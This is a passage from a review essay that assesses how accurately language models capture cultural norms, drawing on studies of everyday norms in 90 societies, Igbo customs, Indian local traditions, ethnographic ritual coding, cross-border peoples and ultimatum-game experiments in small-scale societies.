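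He calculated the correlations between all pairs of answers and measured how far the model's pattern was from the human one. With random draws, the Mistral model that matched Americans well on average had a distance of 1.62, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The model's answers were more strongly correlated with each other than people's were, as if every respondent held a consistent ideology.

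### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Some of these problems arise because researchers ask a model for its own opinion, which may not be stable. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling instead asked models to predict people's answers. Their team's United States study had found that models predict the average American's view of everyday behaviour very well, so they next tested whether models can also predict how other societies differ.

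The human answers come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues published in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated everyday behaviour from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The survey combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. Participants used 41 translations of the questionnaire.

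Eriksson and colleagues then asked GPT-5 five times to estimate each society's average rating of every scenario. After finding two patterns in its answers, they publicly registered their predictions and repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released newer models.

The two main measures are the spread ratio and the cross-society correlation. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio below 1 means the model makes societies look too similar. The cross-society correlation measures how well the model identifies which societies are stricter about a scenario. It is 1 if the estimates rise with the survey averages in an exact straight line, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

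The table applies both measures to one scenario in five invented societies.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Spread ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | | |
| Model X | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Model Y | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Model Z | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

All four rows average zero, which simplifies the arithmetic. The survey's standard deviation is the square root of the mean of its five squared averages. That mean is 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.35 for Model Z, so its spread ratio is 0.5. The correlation is the mean product of the survey averages and Model Z's estimates, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The five products are 0, 0.25, 0, −0.125 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.075, so the correlation is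 0.3.

Model X knows the order of the societies but understates the differences. Model Y gets the size of the differences right but assigns them to the wrong societies. For example, it rates society C as the most relaxed, though C is in the middle. Model Z makes both mistakes, and the real models resemble it most:

| Model | Spread ratio | Cross-society correlation | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
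|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column shows how well a model ranks the 150 scenarios within one society, averaged over all 90 societies. The models do this well because much of the ranking is similar everywhere. Someone who knew only that laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral could rank those two scenarios correctly in most countries. The models do poorly on the cross-society correlation, which removes that shared knowledge and leaves what is particular to each society.

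Some of the weakness comes from chance variation in the survey averages and in the models' answers. After Eriksson and colleagues corrected for its estimated effect, the correlations were 0.26 to 0.40 and the spread ratios 0.47 to 0.54. Within a society, the models spread their ratings of different scenarios more widely than the survey participants did, so the low spread ratios don't simply result from the models avoiding the ends of the scale.

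The models' estimates vary little between societies partly because they correlate weakly with the survey. A forecaster who doesn't know which societies are strict should keep her estimates close to the overall average, because confident guesses in the wrong direction produce larger errors than cautious ones. Model Z's squared errors add up to about 2.4. Doubling its estimates gives them the same spread as the survey's and produces Model Y, whose squared errors add up to 3.5. Stretching the models' estimates would therefore probably make them worse unless their correlation with the survey improved first.

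The models also outperformed a smaller share of individual participants than in the United States study. Averaged over the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to a society's average ratings than the ratings given by 82 per cent of that society's participants. For the other three models, the figure was between 46 and 58 per cent. Each model's lowest figure for a single society was between 2 and 17 per cent.

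When the prompt didn't name a society, the models' ratings were closest to the ones they gave for the United States, except that Claude Opus 4.6's were slightly closer to its ratings for Australia. But these ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, so each model seems to default to its own picture of America.

### Kissing, newspapers and bargaining

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the average cross-society correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models produced a very similar ranking of behaviours.

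The survey had asked participants what someone who disapproved of a scenario would object to. The more often they chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacking sense" for a scenario, the better the models identified the differences between societies. This held after Eriksson and colleagues allowed for how much societies disagreed about each scenario, and it held in all three models for which they had registered the prediction.

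Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people discuss vulgar conduct more openly in writing. A travel guide may warn visitors not to kiss in the street, but its writer has little reason to mention that nobody minds people reading a newspaper in the park. This would fit the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme described. It remains a hypothesis, however, because Eriksson and colleagues studied only 15 behaviours and did not count how often texts discuss them. The models might also have predicted attitudes to kissing from how religious each country is, without having learned anything about kissing there. Researchers could test this by comparing the models' predictions for equally religious societies with different attitudes to kissing.

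Bargaining is the listed behaviour closest to how people make a living, and GPT-5's correlation for it was only 0.12. Whether haggling is polite depends on the seller, the goods and how well the buyer and seller know each other. A rating of bargaining in a restaurant captures little of this, so even a high correlation would have shown little about how traders deal with one another.

### Richer countries, other languages and the passage of time

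If models know less about societies with less text, their errors should be larger in poorer countries, and at first sight they were. Eriksson and colleagues removed each model's general tendency to rate a society's behaviour too harshly or too leniently, then compared the remaining errors with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Across the 85 societies with an index value, the correlations ranged from −0.52 to −0.77, so errors tended to be smaller in more developed societies.

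More developed societies also tended to have more typical norms, and their average ratings varied more between scenarios. The models predicted large differences between scenarios, so their predictions fitted societies with more varied ratings better. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both properties, the predictions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still fitted more developed societies slightly better, while the other two models showed no advantage distinguishable from chance.

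The adjustment may have removed too much. If the models expect large differences between scenarios because they learned from text about rich countries, that expectation is a result of uneven coverage. Development and the size of these differences are also so closely correlated that 85 societies are too few to separate their effects.

Another analysis gives the coverage view less support. Eriksson and colleagues calculated how much of each society's departure from the worldwide average the models reproduced. GPT-5 reproduced 25 per cent in both Western and African societies. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better for African societies (33 per cent) than for Western ones (29 per cent), and all four models did best for Asia. A model that had learned much more about what sets Western societies apart should have scored higher for those societies. Still, the African participants were people whom universities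 and survey organisations could recruit, so these figures are weak evidence about herders.

To test whether English instructions had kept the models from using what they had learned, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios in the local languages of 16 societies, including Kinyarwanda in Rwanda. The cross-society correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The models' answers also varied more between societies, which closed 22 to 69 per cent of the gap with the variation in people's answers. But when the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, the extra variation matched the real differences more closely in only two of the four models.

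Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a useful comparison because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models identified how the two countries differed, whether prompted in English or Arabic. An Arabic prompt may bring out what Arabic speakers in general have written, but it doesn't help the models distinguish Algerians from Saudis.

The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. A survey from 2000 to 2003 had covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the societies, so Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the norms of twenty years earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right 65 per cent of the time. The other three models did no better than guessing that every scenario had become more acceptable, which would have been right 56 per cent of the time. Much of the models' success came from one behaviour,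 listening to music on headphones. When the researchers left it out, only Gemini's estimates were still clearly related to the measured changes. A model with this weakness may describe a grazing route as if herders still used it, even though it was fenced off long ago.

Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack knowledge about particular societies or have it but fail to use it when they produce a number. The models did better in local languages, which suggests that they leave some knowledge unused when prompted in English. Researchers could ask a model to describe in words how people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia view eating in the street, and have people from both countries judge the descriptions. If the descriptions were accurate but the ratings were not, the model would be failing to turn its knowledge into numbers. If the descriptions were interchangeable, the model probably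 doesn't know how the two countries differ.

### What people say and what they do

Even a model that predicted every survey average would capture only what people tell researchers. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said they would not. The people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who had served the couple, but the difference is hard to dismiss.

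In *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), the sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan described the "attitudinal fallacy", the mistake of inferring how people behave from the attitudes they report. They argued that behavior depends heavily on the situation, which researchers learn about by being there. For example, the Balinese farmers' commitment to sharing didn't determine when they planted.

Tao and colleagues cite research in which people's answers to values surveys correlated with their behaviour. But they warn against assuming the same of models, because a model that gives tolerant answers to a questionnaire might not give tolerant advice in a conversation.

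National averages can also hide a model's errors about small groups. Suppose 3 per cent of the people surveyed in a country are herders. If all the herders answer 9 on a ten-point scale and everyone else averages 2, the national average is 2.21. A model that had learned only the majority's views would answer 2, which nearly matches the national average but is wrong for every herder.

There is some evidence that models represent groups within countries unequally. *Implicit bias in digital health*, a study of attitudes to public health, found that models reflected the views of internet users and people with more education and income more faithfully than those of others. The people whose practices are least likely to be written down are probably also the ones whose opinions models represent worst, and a national average would hardly show this.

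Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to survey statistics for another reason. They define a culture by what a group regards as its own, and argue that this often has little to do with the class or education level by which surveys sort people. In Portugal, for instance, people with any amount of schooling may love fado, a traditional style of song. A model could match Portuguese opinions on abortion and authority without knowing what fado means to those who sing it. This is a fair objection to using values surveys to measure a whole culture, though the surveys were designed to measure only values.

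The everyday norms survey has a narrower human sample than the World Values Survey. Its participants had a mean age of 28, and on average 70 per cent of those in each society were students. Interviewers questioned participants in person in Benin and Mauritius. Participants everywhere else answered online, which excluded anyone who was offline or unable to read the questionnaire. None of the survey's 15 behaviours involves working with land, animals or tools.

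Eriksson and colleagues give two reasons to trust the comparison between societies anyway. First, the samples ranked societies much as representative surveys do on belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. This is good evidence that the samples capture broad national differences. Second, in 54 societies with enough students, the students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the whole sample. This is much weaker evidence, because students made up most of the sample and the two averages came largely from the same people. It doesn't show how people in the same country who are unlike the students, such as retired fishermen, would have answered.

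When GPT-5 had to predict the ratings of university students rather than people in general, its average cross-society correlation was 0.30 instead of 0.28. So very little of its poor performance comes from the instruction saying "people" when the sample was students. The models did badly even on young, educated people who are mostly online and whose lives should be among the best documented in their societies.

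Despite these limits, surveys allow comparisons between societies that few other sources do. An anthropologist's account of greetings in one valley may be much richer than any rating, but it can't show whether a model is more accurate about that valley than about the next one unless someone has asked the same questions in both. When a survey puts the same scenario to people in 90 societies, researchers can see where a model's errors are largest and whether a new model has reduced them. A fixed scale also lets researchers calculate how much of an apparent difference is noise.

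Interviewers can also include people who would never write anything that ends up in a training corpus. A woman who has never learned to read can tell a World Values Survey interviewer how much she trusts her neighbours, and her answer counts as much as a professor's. The survey also records respondents' schooling, so researchers could use existing data to compare a model's predictions with the answers of people who had none. In countries where the sample includes few such people, they would need to combine several rounds of interviews.

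## Tests on oral tradition and ritual

A survey rating can show that a model predicts Nigerians will respect their elders, but not whether it can correctly explain what an elder means by a proverb. To test this, researchers have to ask about particular sayings, rites and customs and have someone who knows them mark the answers.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the culture of Igbo speakers, who number about 30 million in southern Nigeria. The team wrote 296 questions from community sources instead of web pages, and native speakers checked them all. The questions cover food, festivals and religion, family, proverbs, manners and funerals. One asks how a family interprets it when a kola nut, which hosts share with guests, breaks into exactly five pieces. Another asks why a family may bury a child without mourning rites. Earlier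 benchmarks often reused questions from elsewhere. Uzor and colleagues point out that one asked for the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate the holiday.

### Choosing an answer and explaining it

Each question about Igbo customs comes in two forms. The model either picks one of four answers or explains the custom in two to four sentences without being given options. Uzor and colleagues tested eight models in English, in Igbo, and with English instructions followed by a question in Igbo. An Igbo linguist then marked the explanations for 59 of the questions, or 177 explanations per model.

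On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the right option 87.0 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2 per cent for answers and 26.0 per cent for explanations. No other model's explanations were fully correct more than 4.5 per cent of the time.

The wrong options help to explain this gap. The proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke* means that people share resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. One wrong option is that everyone must get an equal individual portion, whatever the family hierarchy, "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Someone who knew no Igbo could rule that out, because it sounds like a political manifesto and most readers would expect a Nigerian proverb about sharing to mention the family. In the open form, the same person would see only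 the proverb.

Of the 888 wrong options, 292 replace the Igbo idea with a Western one, or about one per question. Ruling out one option raises the chance of guessing correctly only from 25 to 33 per cent, so a model that scores above 90 per cent must also be rejecting most of the others. Some of those others swap in a Yoruba or Hausa custom, which should be harder to spot unless the wording gives it away. Researchers could check whether it does by giving the options to people who know nothing about the Igbo. If those people scored far above 25 per cent, a model could also do so without knowing Igbo culture.

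*MasalBench* (2026), a test of Persian proverbs, has wrong options that are harder to dismiss. Each proverb appears in a short conversation, and the model has to choose the reason the speaker used it. One wrong option takes the proverb literally, one is unrelated, and one is logical but incorrect. For the Igbo proverb, a logical but incorrect option might be that people should provide for the nuclear family first and the extended family afterwards, which only someone who knew the proverb could reject.

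The multiple-choice scores are also too high to distinguish the models. Across all 296 questions in English, seven of the eight scored at least 96 per cent. The eighth, GPT-OSS 20B, scored 73 per cent, mainly because it often used up its word limit on reasoning and returned no answer.

The explanation scores are probably too low. The linguist could give 0, 1 or 2 marks for cultural accuracy, with 1 for an answer that was partly accurate or superficial. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.062 over 177 answers: four earned a 2, three earned a 1 and 170 earned a 0. Gemini earned a 1 only twice. A model that usually recognised the right answer would probably have given more partly correct explanations than that. The linguist had instructions to choose the lower mark when in doubt, and also gave every answer the same mark for depth as for accuracy. With only one rater, nobody can tell how much this strictness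 affected the scores. Uzor and colleagues plan to have two people mark a sample.

More lenient marking would not close the gap, since even an automated judge far more generous than the linguist gave GPT-4o mini only about a third of the available marks for accuracy.

The models' poor Igbo explains only part of the failure. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0 per cent on the multiple-choice questions in English but 46.1 per cent in Igbo, and two smaller Llama models often produced repetitive nonsense in Igbo. But even in English, the linguist rated only 4 per cent of the explanations as correct. Gemini was an exception, with an average accuracy mark of 0.24 in English and 0.78 in Igbo. It may have learned things from Igbo text that it doesn't use in English. Eriksson and colleagues suspected the same of models that predicted norms better in local languages.

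All eight models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models know. Uzor and colleagues changed or removed questions on which native speakers disagreed, and avoided those whose answer varied by region. This made the answers possible to mark, but it left out the parts of Igbo culture that Igbo people disagree about. Telling a model to answer as someone from Imo or from Ebonyi, two Igbo states, made almost no difference because the right answer was the same for both.

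### When a language model marks the answers

Marking explanations by hand is slow, so many researchers give the job to another language model. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark 1,238 answers from the other seven models and compared its marks with the linguist's. Their average marks for language quality were close, at 1.58 and 1.49 out of 2, but for cultural accuracy Gemini's average was 0.57 and the linguist's was 0.05.

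Judging whether an answer is accurate requires knowledge of the custom or access to the correct answer, while fluency can be judged from the answer alone. Gemini, the judge, had itself given fully correct explanations for only about a quarter of these questions. If it had learned the same mistaken idea of a custom as the model it was marking, it would have marked the mistake as correct. The prompts that Uzor and colleagues published don't include the judge's, so it is unclear whether Gemini was given the correct answers.

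Gemini gave the same accuracy mark as the linguist for 60 per cent of the answers. A program giving every answer zero would have agreed with the linguist at least 94 per cent of the time, because the linguist gave so many zeros. Gemini was one mark away for about 28 per cent of the answers and two marks away for 12.5 per cent. The one-mark differences may arise because automated judges often give scores in the middle of the scale when a language has little training text, a pattern that *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, describes in its review of earlier work. Here that would turn many of the linguist's zeros into ones.

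In *DIWALI* (2025), a study of how models adapt text for Indian readers, two small automated judges also rated cultural relevance higher than five human evaluators did. But the reliability of automated judges can vary between communities. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared judges' ratings of AI-generated stories with those of people from five African communities. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.88 with those of Luo raters and 0.28 with those of AmaXhosa raters. The Luo and AmaXhosa raters agreed among themselves about equally well, so disagreement between human raters can't explain the difference. Checking GPT-5.5 only against Luo raters would therefore have overstated its reliability for the AmaXhosa.

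*Jury Duty* (2026) also objects that researchers often report that an automated judge agrees with people without saying which people. The choice of people also affects new models, because developers use automated judges to train them. A judge that can't tell a real Igbo custom from an invented one would reward a model for describing invented customs fluently.

### Local customs and dominant ones in India

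Sociologists distinguish a society's great tradition, which its elites write down and spread, from its little traditions, the local customs that people pass on mostly by word of mouth. *Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) tested whether five models recognise a little tradition when the great tradition suggests a different answer. The researchers developed 12 situations in discussion with sociologists. In one, a student sees Brahmins, whose caste many Indians expect to be vegetarian, eating meat at a festival in West Bengal. The student asks whether to report this as unacceptable. All five models correctly answered that it was acceptable there.

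Chhikara and colleagues scored both the answer and the explanation. They also tried rewording the situations, having a model write background notes before it answered, and adding a hint. The table converts their percentages into numbers of cases, with correct answers before the slash and correct explanations after it.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | With background notes | With a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
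| GPT-4o | 7 / 5 | 7 / 4 | 10 / 8 | 10 / 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 | 7 / 5 | 5 / 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 / 3 | 6 / 3 | 6 / 4 | 11 / 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 6 / 5 | 9 / 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 / 5 | 6 / 5 | 6 / 5 | 9 / 9 |

With the original wording, every model gave more correct answers than correct explanations, as in the Igbo study. But 12 cases are too few to rank the models. Gemini lost four correct answers when only the wording of the situations changed. The study's case-by-case account also shows 11 correct answers for Gemini in the original wording, instead of 10.

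The improvement from hints is also less impressive than it looks, because several hints named the custom. For example, one case describes a wedding between two frogs, which villagers hold to bring rain. Its hint named the ritual by mentioning "local traditions of Assam such as Bhekuli Biyah". The hint also gave a different state from the case, which is set in Tripura. Still, the models used such hints well, so a model that can't identify a custom from a description may have some information about it that it can use once given the name.

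All five models failed one case in its original wording. A mechanic in a village in Uttar Pradesh wants to marry a woman from his own village and caste without upsetting anyone. The models answered that he could, but in much of north India people are expected to marry outside their village. Villagers of the same caste also often belong to the same *gotra*, a group that claims a common ancestor, and members of a gotra may not marry one another. The models' answers covered caste and gotra but not the village rule. In a similar case about the relative status of two villages, only Gemini answered correctly, and its explanation was wrong.

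In both cases, a local rule forbids a marriage that the person asking wants. In many of the other questions, the right answer is to accept an unfamiliar custom. One asks why a married woman from Kerala's Nayyar community is living with her parents, and offers a choice between "certainly some tension" with her husband and something that "might be a cultural thing". Every model chose the second. A model that politely accepted anything unfamiliar would do well on such questions without knowing the customs, but would fail the two marriage cases.

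A lack of written sources probably doesn't fully explain the failure over the mechanic's marriage, since Chhikara and colleagues cite a 1961 article on village exogamy, the rule against marrying within the village. They suggest that models often have information about a tradition but don't apply it to a practical case. Some of their expected answers are debatable, though. One treats women of the Chamar caste as more independent than Kshatriya women because Chamar women earn money, which is a sweeping claim about millions of people.

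Native speakers also translated the situations into regional languages. GPT-4o and Llama gave as many correct answers as before, but the other three gave fewer, with Gemini falling from 10 to 6. The newer Gemini in the Igbo study did better in the local language, so a local language may help only once a model has learned enough of it.

### With the description in front of the model

A model might fail the Igbo and Indian questions because it had never learned about the customs. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) largely removed that explanation by giving models the relevant text. They took 567 descriptions of rituals in 73 cultures, with a median length of 653 words, from a large archive of ethnographies and asked seven models which of 121 features each ritual had, such as dancing, fasting or a high level of emotional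 arousal. Anthropologists code texts this way to compare many societies, turning thick descriptions into thin ones.

Goodall and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of features in a model's output that are actually present, and recall is the share of features actually present that appear in the output. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high.

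Suppose 10 of 100 rituals include dancing in unison, and a model labels 20 rituals as including it, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4, its recall is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, and its F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 1.2 = 0.53. The model classifies 86 of the 100 rituals correctly. A program that always labeled dancing as absent would classify 90 correctly, but its F1 would be zero. F1 is therefore a better measure when most features are absent from most rituals, as they were here.

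On the main set of 115 features, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B had the best F1, at 0.41, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39. The best models scored above 0.60 on what a ritual was for, such as a funeral or an initiation, and on movement and singing, which ethnographers usually mention outright. All of them scored below 0.30 on features that a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort.

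A single expert had coded nearly all of these features, so a low score could mean that a model's answers differed from the expert's without being wrong. A second set of features covered whether people sang, chanted, prayed, marched, danced or otherwise moved in unison. This set gives a fairer comparison because two people coded each ritual independently, and the best F1 on it was 0.54.

Goodall and colleagues measured the human coders' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 for singing, 0.79 for dancing and 0.25 for other movements in unison. The best model's F1 score matched the human figure for dancing, at 0.79, but was only 0.75 for singing. On marching and other movements, which the human coders also found difficult, some models slightly exceeded the human figure.

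These matches are only approximate, because F1 and kappa are different measures. In the example of 100 rituals, the model and the coder agree on 86 per cent, and they would agree on 74 per cent by chance. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the greatest possible improvement, or (0.86 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.46. The same answers have an F1 of 0.53, so comparing a model's F1 with a human kappa can overstate the model's performance.

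The singing results show most clearly that the models' difficulty isn't always a lack of text. Two trained readers who had not attended the rituals could agree from the written descriptions about who sang in unison, but the models could not do this as reliably. If a model struggles with these descriptions in its prompt, adding them to its training data would not obviously help. For the other movements, the human readers often disagreed too, so either the descriptions left out what they needed or the definition was too vague.

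Human coders rarely reported a feature that was absent but missed about half of those that were present, while most models reported too many features. The models over-reported more on longer texts, perhaps because these contained more passages that superficially resembled a feature. For instance, a model could easily mistake a description of mourners walking to a grave for synchronous marching.

One model, Perplexity Sonar, received only the ritual's name, its culture and the source details, so it had to search the web. It did better on European rituals than on rituals from any other region, as expected under the coverage view.

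A better coding guide might have raised all the scores. The models received short definitions without worked examples, and a person unfamiliar with the project's conventions might also have struggled to rate arousal from 0 to 5. Goodall and colleagues did not train any model for the task, and newer models may do better.

### Knowing a fact and mentioning it

A model may also have learned something about a community but leave it out when answering an open question. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied this in *Knowing Is Not Telling* for nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border. One is known as the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand. Official Chinese sources describe such peoples as national minorities, though their languages, festivals and family ties extend into Myanmar, Laos, Thailand or Vietnam.

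For each people, Sun and colleagues wrote 11 open questions and paired each with a yes-or-no question about a related fact. They asked the two questions separately so that the yes-or-no question couldn't prompt the model to mention the fact. In one case, a model answered yes when asked whether the Hani and the Akha share a culture, but its answer to the open question stated that there was no connection across the border.

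An automated judge then gave each open answer a score from 4 to 12 for how fully it treated the people in question as a community that crosses borders. Its scores agreed fairly well (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) with those of annotators who had both ties to the community and training in ethnology. The annotators used a reference document about each people. Gemini, the linguist's counterpart in the Igbo study, may not have had one.

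Missing knowledge does not seem to explain the poor answers, because models did not score significantly lower when they got the paired fact wrong. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 8.50 when they got it right and 8.35 when they got it wrong, a difference within chance variation. Three other models, scored by a different judge, also showed no significant difference.

Descriptions of these peoples depended much more on the model and the language. Sun and colleagues found that 10.1 per cent of GPT-5.1's English answers reduced a people to a single national identity in one of five ways, such as mentioning its relatives abroad only as an aside. The figure was 62.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2's answers in Chinese.

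Only one of the 99 yes-or-no questions, about the Lahu, was answered incorrectly by all five models in both languages. This suggests that the facts were usually available to the models. However, yes-or-no questions are an even easier test of recognition than questions with four options. If the correct answer was usually yes, a model inclined to agree could answer correctly without knowing the facts. Sun and colleagues reversed the order of "yes" and "no", which hardly changed the answers, but that doesn't rule out a tendency to agree. Including false claims about shared festivals would test for one.

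An omission isn't always a fault. Someone who asks what religion the Dai practise may not need to hear about Thailand. But a reader who doesn't know that the community lives on both sides of a border won't know to ask about it. For that reader, a model that omits the fact is little more useful than one that never learned it. More training text about the Lahu might fix the question that every model failed, but the other omissions call for changes in how models select and present what they have learned.

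### Whether an explanation shows understanding

Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, tried to score thick understanding directly. They gave ten models situations from four datasets and asked whether some behaviour was acceptable. In the thin version, the model answered with a label such as yes or no. In the thick version, it also gave its reasons, usually in two to four sentences, and GPT-5 marked them. Each dataset had its own measure:

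| Measure | What the reasons had to do | Range of the ten models' scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Include every essential part of the relevant norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | Reflect the particular group's norm, not a general one | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | Interpret a cultural symbol correctly | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

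GPT-5's scores correlated well with those of three trained annotators, at 0.72 to 0.81. Unlike Gemini in the Igbo study, GPT-5 was definitely given the relevant norm or symbol description, so it only had to compare two texts.

Vo and Koyejo conclude that thin tests overestimate cultural competence. The low scores for coverage and specificity support this, but the results for the labels are mixed. When every answer counted equally, models usually did better in the thin version. When each type of answer counted equally, however rare, the average F1 was 0.67 in the thin version and 0.74 in the thick one. By that measure, the models made better judgements when asked for an explanation, and the thin test underestimated them.

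The coverage score is also a doubtful measure of thick understanding. The judge accepted an explanation only if it clearly matched or paraphrased the written norm. In Geertz's example, a model could get full marks for explaining that a wink is a private signal between friends, even if the boy was making fun of somebody else's wink. A language model wrote the situations in the specificity test from an existing collection of cultural statements. People reviewed the situations, but the test still depends on what somebody had already written down.

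Ryle and Polanyi argued that explaining a practice and doing it well are separate abilities, so a person can have either one without the other. A host who explains the custom of sharing kola nuts badly can still demonstrate it well to guests. A text-only model can respond only in words, so its explanations count for more in a test than a person's would, and they are easier to produce by paraphrasing a source.

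A test of how people use a proverb would be harder to pass in this way. Igbo speakers could write 50 new scenes in which someone quotes the proverb about sharing, half of them apt and half slightly wrong. In one, a man might quote it to his elder brother, who has already given the wider family its share. The model would only have to say whether the proverb fits, so nobody would need to mark an explanation, and the model couldn't rely on ruling out implausible options. Other Igbo speakers could judge the same scenes to measure how far they agree. A model that explained the proverb well but couldn't tell apt scenes from wrong ones would probably be repeating a definition. One that judged the scenes as well as the Igbo speakers but explained the proverb badly would be like the host.

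## Tests on small-scale societies and local livelihoods

Researchers can test a model on a written proverb, but they can't write down how people share a catch or a harvest in the same way, because people may describe one rule and follow another. Economists avoid this problem by observing how people divide real money in games. In the late 1990s, a group of anthropologists and economists took such games to small-scale societies, which are communities of foragers, herders, gardeners or fishers organised mainly by kinship and locality. How people played varied with how they made a living, and another team has since tried to reproduce the results with a language model.

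### Dividing a day's wages

In the ultimatum game, a researcher sets aside a sum of money, usually a day's wages or more, for two players. One player, the proposer, offers part of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and never learn each other's identity. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer the smallest possible amount. University students, however, offer 40 to 45 per cent on average and reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

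*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. In the ultimatum game, the average offer was 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga, who garden in the Peruvian Amazon. It was 44 per cent among the Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, and 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

These offers resemble what people do at home. A whaling canoe needs a crew of a dozen or more, and the harpooner, crew, sailmaker and others each get set parts of a large catch. Machiguenga families work almost entirely on their own. More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30 per cent, yet responders refused only one of the 21, so they apparently didn't find a small share insulting. The Orma played a different game, in which each player could pay into a common pot. They called it the *harambee*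 game, after the local collections for roads and schools, and put in 58 per cent of their money.

Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders often refused offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there puts a person in debt to the giver, who may choose when and how to collect. Someone who knew only that the Au value generosity would probably expect them to welcome such an offer.

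To test the link with livelihood, the researchers ranked the societies by how much people gained from working with others outside the family and by how far they relied on markets. In the 2001 analysis, the two rankings together explained 68 per cent of the variance in average offers. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, used a broader market index that also counted the size and political complexity of settlements. They put the share at 47 per cent after adjusting for the number of variables.

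The later analysis amounts to a formula for the average offer, in per cent:

estimated offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation score + 1.2 × market score

The Machiguenga score 1 for cooperation and 4.5 for markets, so the formula gives 26.1 + 2.1 + 5.4 = 33.6. The Lamalera score 7 and 9, so the formula gives 51.6. Both estimates are closer to the middle than the real offers, but in the right order.

The formula fails for two neighbouring peoples in Ecuador, the Achuar and Quichua of Conambo. They intermarry, and their scores are nearly the same, so the formula predicts an average offer of about 31 per cent for both. Achuar proposers offered 43 per cent on average and Quichua proposers 25 per cent, even though the researchers paired players at random, which gave both groups the same chance of refusal. One group's behaviour was therefore a poor guide to the other's. The exact size of the gap is uncertain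 because each group had only about 15 proposers.

Henrich and colleagues also say they can't tell whether livelihoods shaped the offers or the other way round. Their rankings were partly subjective, because the fieldworkers stood in a line and swapped places until each agreed with the people on either side about which of the societies they studied relied more on markets. The patterns they found between societies mostly did not hold among individuals in the same society. Wealth, schooling and paid work rarely predicted what an individual offered, although Orma who worked for wages did offer more. Telling a model a player's income and education would therefore be a poor substitute for telling it where the player lives.

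### Simulated members of six societies

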